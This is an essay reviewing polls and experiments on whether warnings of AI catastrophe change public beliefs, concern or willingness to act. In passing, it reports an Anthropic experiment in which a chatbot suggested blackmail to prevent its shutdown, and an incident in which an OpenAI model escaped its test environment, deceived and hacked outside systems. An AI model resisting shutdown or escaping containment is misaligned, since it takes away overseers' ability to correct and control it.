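A sincere warning can still advertise AI's power. Calo counts some of the 2023 signatories as friends and mentors, and he thinks most of them are genuinely afraid. A warning meant to sell AI would be weaker evidence of danger, but a sincere one could impress listeners just as much.

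Warnings might also fail as advertising. Axios reports that people who hear that today's AI will transform their lives see little sign of it in their own experience, while people who hear that tomorrow's AI will be far more powerful ask why companies are racing to build it. Some conclude that the warnings are marketing and presumably discount them. Calo, Ng and Kayser-Bril argue from what companies stand to gain, and none of them measured what listeners believed before and after a warning. Only experiments that do so can settle whether warnings make people think AI is more capable or closer to matching humans.

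## The case that warnings of catastrophe miss most people

Trippenbach and colleagues think that most people don't take in warnings of catastrophe. In November 2025, they pointed out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had produced no mass movement for regulating AI. They believe the danger is real and want the public to demand protection from it. But they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, because they think three features of human psychology stop most people from engaging with that threat.

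### Why people might not take it in

One proposed reason that warnings of catastrophe miss most people is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the reminder. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book that Soares co-wrote, to get people's attention briefly and then make them reject the message.

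The laboratory evidence for terror management theory is shakier than its supporters suggest. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death defended their country more strongly against criticism than people who had written about something else. In the Many Labs 4 project, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the result, though defenders of the theory object that the project departed from its own plan.

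People don't always avoid the subject, either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a YouTube video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested using blackmail to prevent its own shutdown. The video flopped until its maker, Drew Spartz, changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. The reminder of death did not stop these viewers from clicking, though some may still have dismissed what they watched, as the theory predicts.

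Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion, and few people guess anything close to that. The evidence for this bias is strong. When the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people in 1975 to continue a fast-growing series, it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Even educated people who know about the bias show it. The bias may lead them to find *AI 2027* unrealistic, since in that scenario AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

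But this bias mainly affects beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Someone who underestimates how quickly repeated doubling adds up will expect powerful AI too late, and may still fear it as much as anyone else. The bias also matters only when people have to extrapolate the growth themselves. When Hinton said that general AI might arrive sooner than he had thought, people could accept or reject his forecast without extrapolating anything.

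The remaining barrier is that people have no personal experience to relate the warnings to. In experiments from the 1970s, people remembered words better after considering whether the words described them, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so Trippenbach and colleagues expect warnings of one to feel abstract, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child. That is plausible, and later studies have confirmed the self-reference effect, but the experiments measured memory. They don't show that people disbelieve in dangers they have never experienced.

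Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their application of these theories to AI is "inferential". They also discuss an awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which they credit with changing public opinion and policy. They argue that the film worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, having a reference point was enough for the warning to work, and the fear of death was not much of an obstacle.

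### Ranking eighteen messages

The team surveyed 1,063 American adults on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would move people to act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message that people pick as best and worst about equally often scores around zero.

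Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Respondents more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it in their abstract as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

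These scores only compare the messages with one another. They could look the same whether all 18 messages had made people much more willing to act or none had, and some theme would come last either way. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could change its average a lot. A message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but did better than those about extinction, which is a problem for the theory about death.

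The test also recorded what people thought would make them act, which can be very different from what actually makes them act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and make work worse. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to want politicians to intervene, but no more willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. The researchers found no remaining effect on policy preferences when they questioned some participants again about two months later.

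The theme that did best in the message test did not mobilize people in an experiment with a control group. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### How low AI ranks

The team also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. Yet 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Seismic Foundation, the organization behind the survey, read the results more hopefully. Its press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), announced that concern about AI was about to become mainstream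 because people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. The two readings are compatible, since someone who ranks unemployment near the top may be thinking partly of AI.

Other pollsters have found similar rankings. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge* (2026) found that war, climate change and extreme poverty were the top tier of urgent problems across 33 markets. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the public's main concerns about AI are misinformation, job losses and privacy, and that fewer people worry about threats to the economy or civilization.

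A 2026 poll by the British firm Public First points the other way. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of the more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many of them described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Concern may have grown since 2025, but asking about the next five years also favors AI over problems that people face today, and the mix of countries was different.

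Trippenbach and colleagues also examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low even at their peak, when the 2023 statement came out, and barely rose in response to the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and the lawsuit that followed. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more sharply at the same time, so a story about death got people's attention when they could picture the victim.

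The search data are the weakest part of the case, because people search Google when they are curious, and many who fear AI would never use the word "extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues accept that searches are volatile and a limited guide to what the public cares about. Polls are steadier. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was again 52 percent in June 2026. If warnings made people more concerned in general between 2023 and 2026, something else reduced their concern by about as much.

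### Believing it without making it a priority

Voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to make it a top issue. The clearest evidence is a poll that The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27 percent of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, 6 percent made AI a top-two issue, and only about 2 percent did both. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top-two issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Given the rounding, there may be no difference.

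This is a problem for anyone who hopes that frightening people will be enough to make them demand action. It is also a problem for the claim that the warnings failed to register, since more than a quarter of voters already believed the most extreme version of them. (Whether they learned it from experts or from *The Terminator* is another matter.)

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. It is also possible that some voters think nothing can be done about extinction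 or that it is a long way off, or that, when limited to two issues, they chose more immediate concerns such as the cost of groceries and health care.

Some focus groups in the summer of 2026 support Jain's view. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July, the participants heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced their warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, engaged in deception and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants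 had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They stopped treating talk of catastrophe as fearmongering.

This is close to a direct comparison between expert worry and a concrete event, and the event worked better. The comparison is rough, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, and gives no sample sizes. Still, the August sessions suggest that people can take a warning of catastrophe seriously if a past event makes it believable. Trippenbach and colleagues would not be surprised that a concrete example helped, but they conclude that extinction is the wrong subject, whereas the focus groups suggest that it may only need better evidence.

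### Mobilizing people and changing their minds

The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, consists of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They are choosing a message for a campaign, so it makes sense for them to study what would get people to sign petitions. They hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to independent audits and safety tests, which would also help to prevent a catastrophe. Other AI safety groups are paying YouTube creators to warn millions of viewers about extinction, so Trippenbach and Scala are not simply telling their allies what they want to hear.

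But Trippenbach and colleagues' measures are a poor guide to belief. Suppose a warning raises a woman's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 2 percent to 10. She might still find a message about her children's safety more compelling, still name rent and health care as her top issues, and never search for "AI extinction". The warning would have failed on every one of their measures, even though it had changed her belief. The measures would also miss a change in her beliefs about how fast AI is advancing.

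They do cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and they treat it as a bad sign that this figure has held steady. The steady figure could equally mean that most people had already heard the warning and accepted some of it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which collected spoken answers in May, found that Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads "landed with many respondents", though most did not trust him to manage the danger.

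Trippenbach and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about extinction. But at the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, and that the people who had known least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. These people had chosen to attend, so they may be unusually willing to think about extinction. Researchers would need to show the warning to people who did not seek it out to learn how everyone else responds. None of the polls and message tests here did that with a control group, and all of them predate the warnings of September 2026.

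## Experiments on warnings and beliefs about danger

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril's charge against AI executives depends on this hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi showed warnings of catastrophe to people who had not sought them out and compared their answers with those of a control group. They also measured whether the warnings made AI seem more dangerous.

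### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment, one randomly chosen group read five headlines, with a few opening lines each, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

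In the February experiment, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. The warnings raised ratings for catastrophic outcomes by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and by 0.25 when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is common on such scales, the effect size (Cohen's d) is a little over 0.2. That is small but about twice the largest effect of the 97 percent message on climate beliefs, perhaps because fewer people have made up their minds about AI. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in June, the warnings raised ratings by 0.31 points. That is about 3 percent of the scale's length, compared with 6 percent on the shorter scale in June, and could be due to chance.

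Hoes and Gilardi's question is ambiguous. Someone who reads that AI might wipe out humanity may conclude that it is very powerful and rate it as more "capable" of a catastrophe, without expecting one to happen. Hoes and Gilardi worried that the question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so for the later experiments they wrote separate questions about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its significance. But the increase they report for catastrophe comes from the original question. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that headlines make AI seem more able to cause a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that headlines make readers expect one.

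The warnings did not make people take present harms less seriously. In February, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, and in June by 0.12, though the June difference could be due to chance. One result from May did fit the distraction hypothesis, as readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, so the drop in May was probably due to chance.

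Narayanan, who argued in 2023 that other risks from AI were more urgent than extinction, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong that warnings about extinction would distract people from those risks. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He noted that warnings could also distract the campaigners who influence policy, which a survey of individuals can't test, but he didn't think that had happened either.

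Participants thought present harms were much more likely than catastrophes, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes them as "much more worried" about present risks. They also thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as present harms. People picturing human extinction would be unlikely to rate its impact the same as that of biased software, so many participants probably had something milder in mind or gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad.

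### Longer and more frightening texts

In May 2024, researchers gave each of 3,165 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, a matching article on its benefits, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether AI would be bad or good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The risk article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the benefit article raised it by 0.40. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and lowered trust in science by 0.22.

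A change of 0.80 is large for one article. An earlier experiment showed people pictures and a single sentence warning, among other things, that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no message.

But the longer article had advantages that most warnings lack. It covered the same five topics as the questions that followed, so a person who had just read that students might stop learning to write was asked, a minute later, about AI and education. It dealt with everyday harms and left out extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a check that couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article. People who skim may be less worried about AI to begin with, and if so, removing them explains some of the difference between the groups.

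Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, ran the closest test of an article warning of catastrophe. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse by bad actors or loss of human control. One focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

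The frightening article raised perceived risk most and the hopeful one least. Among readers of the frightening article, 9 percent rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the weakest theme for moving people to act, so a theme can be worse than others at prompting action and still change what readers believe.

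Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, partly because they were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences among the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

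Johanna acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistics. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Every article said that AI was advancing rapidly, so readers may have grown more afraid partly because they now expected powerful AI sooner.

### A talk and ten media items

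The Harvard event in March 2026 gave people far more than 400 words, and their mean estimate of the risk rose by about 6 points. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, and recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median rose 20 points by moving up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

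How much people changed depended on what they already knew:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what one would expect if people were responding to the arguments, since those who already knew them had less to learn. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. The last row covers two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it cautiously, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise found that short readings produced no significant change among AI experts. One weakness is that the audience reported their earlier knowledge only after the event,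 when someone whose mind the talk had just changed might well underestimate how much she had known.

The people who chose to attend were also unusual, since 93 percent agreed with the 2023 statement before Soares spoke. People who already believe there is an even chance of catastrophe may respond differently from people who have never considered the possibility.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, surveyed people with much lower estimates. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one of ten real media items, including a video of Elon Musk, another by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a short *Vox* explainer and several Dutch newspaper articles. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and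 estimated the chance that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

Participants' lists of what might kill everyone also changed. According to the organizers' reply to readers of *Paper Summary*, more than 90 percent of participants had not mentioned AI or robots at first, and typically named climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic. Afterwards, about 40 percent either added AI or moved it higher. Some of this change is unavoidable, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will have AI in mind when answering the question. The method also counted a rise in a participant's ranking of AI as a success but a fall as no effect, so random changes of mind could only add to the total.

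The study had no control group and did not follow up with participants to see whether the change lasted. Its sample also leaned left. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's summary, warned that 74 percent of Prolific's American participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose for every item, by between 4 and 11 points. The largest rise followed a *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, which called for shutting down the development of advanced AI. One of the smallest followed a Fox News article in which Hinton said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Only 50 people saw each item, so the margin of error when comparing any two is about 0.4 on d. Fewer participants also trusted Fox News than *Time*. The difference between these two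 items is therefore weak evidence that a long argument from a campaigner persuades people better than a cautious remark from a famous scientist.

### The expert estimate that lowered belief

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a survey testing which arguments that AI is an existential risk the American public finds convincing. Katja Grace and Nathan Young collected ten such arguments and surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again.

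Before reading anything, respondents put the chance at 24 percent on average, with a median of 11 percent. In the main round, 65 percent gave the same answer, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, a gap this large between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would still arise by chance about one time in seventeen in a sample of 500.

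Grace and Young also included a dummy argument. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It was among the three least effective at raising estimates, as it should have been, but respondents rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they thought AI probably would contribute to music. These ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changed people's minds. For example, one respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

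The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates, behind even the one about music. Grace found this interesting because people who worry about extinction often point to what experts think. The published version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that AI researchers and forecasting experts are among the people best placed to judge the danger, and that the typical member of these groups often puts "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on extinction or something similar.

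The number probably did the damage. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that the survey version gave 5 percent as its example, and more than half of the respondents had already written down something higher. They expected a larger number from experts who were supposed to be alarmed. Suppose that people who hear an expert estimate move part of the way toward it:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × expert estimate

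Here w is the weight the listener gives to the experts. If w is 0.3 and the experts say 5 percent, someone who started at 1 percent rises to 2.2 percent. The median respondent, who started at 11 percent, falls to 9.2 percent, and someone who started at 24 percent falls to 18.3 percent. Because so many people start above 5 percent, the average falls. Those people become less afraid even though they understood the message and trusted the experts.

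The choice of statistic could reverse the effect. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Grace led, the median answer to a nearly identical question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, as Kestin and Soares report. With the same weight, a listener who starts at 11 percent falls to 9.2 on hearing the median and rises to 12.6 on hearing the mean. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent would leave the same listener's estimate roughly unchanged. The 2023 statement avoids the problem because it gives no probability, so readers can imagine any number they think would justify its words.

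This explanation fits the data, but Grace and Young did not test it. With eleven arguments in the main round, only about 45 people read each one, so the ranking is rough and an argument could come last partly by chance. People may also find any appeal to authority less persuasive than a reason. The starting estimates also depend on how the survey asks for them. Respondents who clicked on a range gave lower numbers than those who typed a figure or moved a slider, possibly because buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made small answers seem acceptable. If most people's real belief is closer to 1 percent, hearing 5 percent from experts ought to raise it.

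Counterarguments had an even stronger effect than the number. In the first round, Grace and Young had listed a few of them under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them and 12 stayed put. When they took the counterarguments out, more people went up than down. So a warning that is honest about the objections can leave people less worried than no warning at all, at least when the objections come last and nobody answers them. At Harvard, Kestin put objections to Soares for half an hour, and the audience still grew more worried. One difference is that Soares could reply. (A reader suggested that Grace and Young try this too, by following each counterargument with a response.)

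### Comparing the results

The table compares the main studies above. It leaves out the Observatory's smaller April 2023 repeat, which used the same method as its first study.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Control group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Five headlines about catastrophe | Yes | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a 1–5 scale of AI's capability to cause catastrophe |
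| Mock news articles, May 2024 | 3,165 Americans | One article on everyday risks | Yes, but only article readers had to pass a time check | Expected effects of AI 0.80 worse on a 1–7 scale |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | One frightening article about catastrophe | Yes | "Extremely high" risk: 9%, against 2% in the control group |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 Americans | One short argument | Only the argument about music | Average chance of catastrophe up 1.3 points |
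| Otto | 500 Americans and Dutch people | One video or article | No | Average chance of extinction up from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | A talk, a conversation and questions | No | Average chance of catastrophe up from 50.5% to 56.9% |

Every study found that warnings raised concern on average, though the rise in Grace and Young's main round was tiny. In the last three rows, where people gave percentages, the short written arguments moved their answers by about 1 point, and the videos, articles and live event by 6 or 7. The longer messages may have been more persuasive, but the studies that used them had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the 6 or 7 points the messages caused. The music argument shows that people change their answers in both directions even after reading something irrelevant.

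The studies in the table all measured beliefs right after the warning, so they cannot show whether the effects last. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on job losses, the effect on policy preferences had disappeared about two months later. Effects on beliefs about catastrophe could fade as quickly.

### Who gives the warning

None of these studies isolates the effect of knowing that experts are worried. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines reported dangers, Johanna's articles explained them, and Soares argued in person that they were real. It is also hard to tell whether a famous name helped in the cases where one appeared. The most effective item in the Observatory's first study seems to have been a CNN video about a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, and one reader of Otto's summary credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, replied that a CNBC article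 mostly about Hawking had not been especially effective. Most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and Kraus thought Barrat might just be a good speaker.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told 2,142 Americans either that AI could save energy or that it consumed energy on the scale of whole countries, and attributed the text to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group's average belief about AI's effect on the environment was 8.5. The text about energy consumption lowered this by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30.4 when attributed to a news outlet, so the messenger made almost no difference. It also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, even though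 it discussed only environmental costs.

This is some evidence that people respond more to what a warning says than to who says it. However, the journalists in the experiment were passing on scientists' findings, so both versions carried some scientific authority. A journalist can also look up energy use, but nobody can look up the chance that AI will escape human control, and listeners may rely more on the speaker's expertise when there is no fact to check.

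In an experiment of April 2026, Meijuan Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults a mock post on the social network Weibo that described a risk from AI (Zhang 2026, *Data for*). Depending on their group, participants saw the post attributed to scientists, AI companies, the government, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. Comparing scientists with AI companies would show whether people discount a warning from someone with a product to sell. Zhang measured fear of AI, trust and the credibility of the post, and has released the raw data separately from the manuscript that analyzes them. With about 106 people for each source, only differences of about 0.27 standard deviations or more would show up clearly. Because everyone saw a warning, the experiment can show whose warning frightens people most but not how much difference a warning makes.

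*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* used messages saying that experts agree AI is beneficial. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study using messages that experts agree AI is dangerous.

Such an experiment should vary the experts' estimate. Different groups could read that experts put the chance of extinction at 1, 5, or 20 percent, or that experts are seriously worried, with no figure. If Grace and Young's respondents were moving toward the number they read, the 1 percent version would lower the average estimate most and the 20 percent version would lower it least or raise it. If expert opinion doesn't affect people's estimates, the average would stay about the same in every group.

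## Experiments on warnings and beliefs about the speed of AI progress

Critics who describe AI warnings as marketing make four claims, and the easiest to test is that warnings make AI seem more capable. If they are right, people who read about a possible AI catastrophe should expect AI to match humans sooner. Most researchers who have shown people frightening material about AI did not ask about this expectation. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made AI seem more "capable" of causing a catastrophe, but someone could believe that of a fairly unintelligent system that controls a power grid. Two other experiments come closer to testing the claim. In one, people read about catastrophe and answered questions about what AI will be able to do. In the other, they read expert forecasts with dates.

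### Before and after three frightening texts

Hou and colleagues mainly studied whether language that likens machines to people changes readers' opinions, and found that it made little or no difference. They added the packet on AI catastrophe to check that a single reading session could change anyone's opinions at all. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, the *New York Times* article on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of the experiment in which a chatbot turned to blackmail.

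The 97 readers had no background in computer science. Before and after reading, they answered the same six questions about AI replacing human work, two of which measure beliefs about the speed of AI progress fairly directly. In one, readers said whether AI systems would be at least as good as human doctors at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years. In the other, they said the same about teachers and children's education.

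Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the answers are if the reading changed people's views than if it did not. They treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives the factors for the frightening packet, inverted where they are below 1 and so favor no change. It also gives the range of changes in the four groups who read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems.

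| Belief | Change after the frightening packet | Changes in the four neutral groups | Bayes factor for the frightening packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 on a five-point scale | +0.05 to +0.13 | 147,324 for a change |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 on a five-point scale | +0.13 to +0.27 | 37 for a change |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 on a five-point scale | −0.75 to −0.29 | 1.5 for no change |
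| AI will match doctors in 10 to 20 years | −4 percentage points | −6 to 0 | 2.3 for no change |
| AI will match teachers in 10 to 20 years | +4 percentage points | −1 to +4 | 1.8 for no change |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 percentage points | −3 to +4 | 2.6 for a change |
| Average of all six questions on work | 0 percentage points | −1 to +2 | 7 for no change |

Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, but the neutral groups can serve as a rough control group. The neutral groups' view of AI's effect on society improved slightly, so taking part doesn't explain why the frightened readers' view got worse. The neutral groups also answered the same new questions about safety testing and became more confident, so those questions can't explain the frightened readers' loss of confidence.

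Comparison with the neutral groups changes the result on losing control of AI even more. Without that comparison, readers of the frightening packet seem to have become slightly less worried, and Hou and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. But the later questions described more extreme possibilities, such as humans being unable to turn AI off, and every group agreed with them less. Agreement among readers of the frightening packet fell 0.15 to 0.61 points less than in the neutral groups, so the packet probably increased their fear of losing control. The comparison is rough because the neutral texts were about different subjects.

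The evidence on speed is weaker than the 7 to 1 in the last row suggests. That figure depends on the researchers' assumption that a real effect on questions like these would typically be around 12 percentage points. The published figures imply that the average could have moved by 3 or 4 points in either direction undetected, which is about the size of a small effect.

The average also combines different kinds of belief. Two of the six questions asked what people would want, such as whether they would prefer an AI system to manage their medical treatment. After reading about blackmail, fewer people preferred AI doctors (down 6 points) or AI teachers (down 4), while more people thought AI would put human experts out of a job (up 9). These changes cancel out in the average, even though someone can become more likely to prefer a human doctor and also more likely to expect AI to replace human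 doctors.

The 9-point rise is the best evidence in this experiment for the critics' claim, but it is weak because the Bayes factor is under 3 and it was one of 13 results. The question was also about jobs rather than ability, and on the question about doctors, which was about ability, belief in AI fell by 4 points. These results neither show that frightening people makes them expect faster progress nor rule out a modest effect.

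If anything, the packet gave the critics an advantage. It described AI progress as "rapid and unpredictable", and in it Hinton said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer believed this. If readers came to believe that AI was progressing faster, the cause could therefore have been these remarks rather than the alarm.

So little may have changed because the questions were too blunt. A reader who had expected AI to match doctors in 19 years and now expected it in 11 would give the same answer both times. Results from the neutral groups support this suspicion. Two of these groups, with 337 readers in all, read excerpts from OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, which compared the model's performance on hard tests with that of PhD students. Although the excerpts advertised AI's abilities, the share of these readers who thought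 AI would match doctors did not rise. Either people's beliefs about the future of medicine are hard to change, or the question could not detect the change.

### Forecasts with dates

In their experiment on AI and jobs, Menon and Zhang addressed speed directly by giving people expert forecasts dated 2026, 2030 or 2060. If warnings make AI seem to be moving faster, explicit expert forecasts should do so at least as well.

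The forecasts barely changed people's beliefs about the speed of AI progress. According to UC Merced, people who read them expected jobs to be automated somewhat earlier than the control group did, but the difference was not meaningful. Readers were also slightly more concerned about unemployment, but shorter timelines generally did not worry them more than longer ones.

Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* started from the theory that people take risks more seriously when the risks feel close, which implies that 2026 should have been the most frightening. *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the worry question was about job losses within the next decade. Oddly, then, reading about 2060 made people more worried about a period that would end in 2034.

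Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the 2060 forecast easier to believe than the 2026 one. In March 2024, people told that AI might replace nurses and teachers by 2026 could see no sign of it in hospitals or schools, whereas nothing they could observe conflicted with a forecast for 2060.

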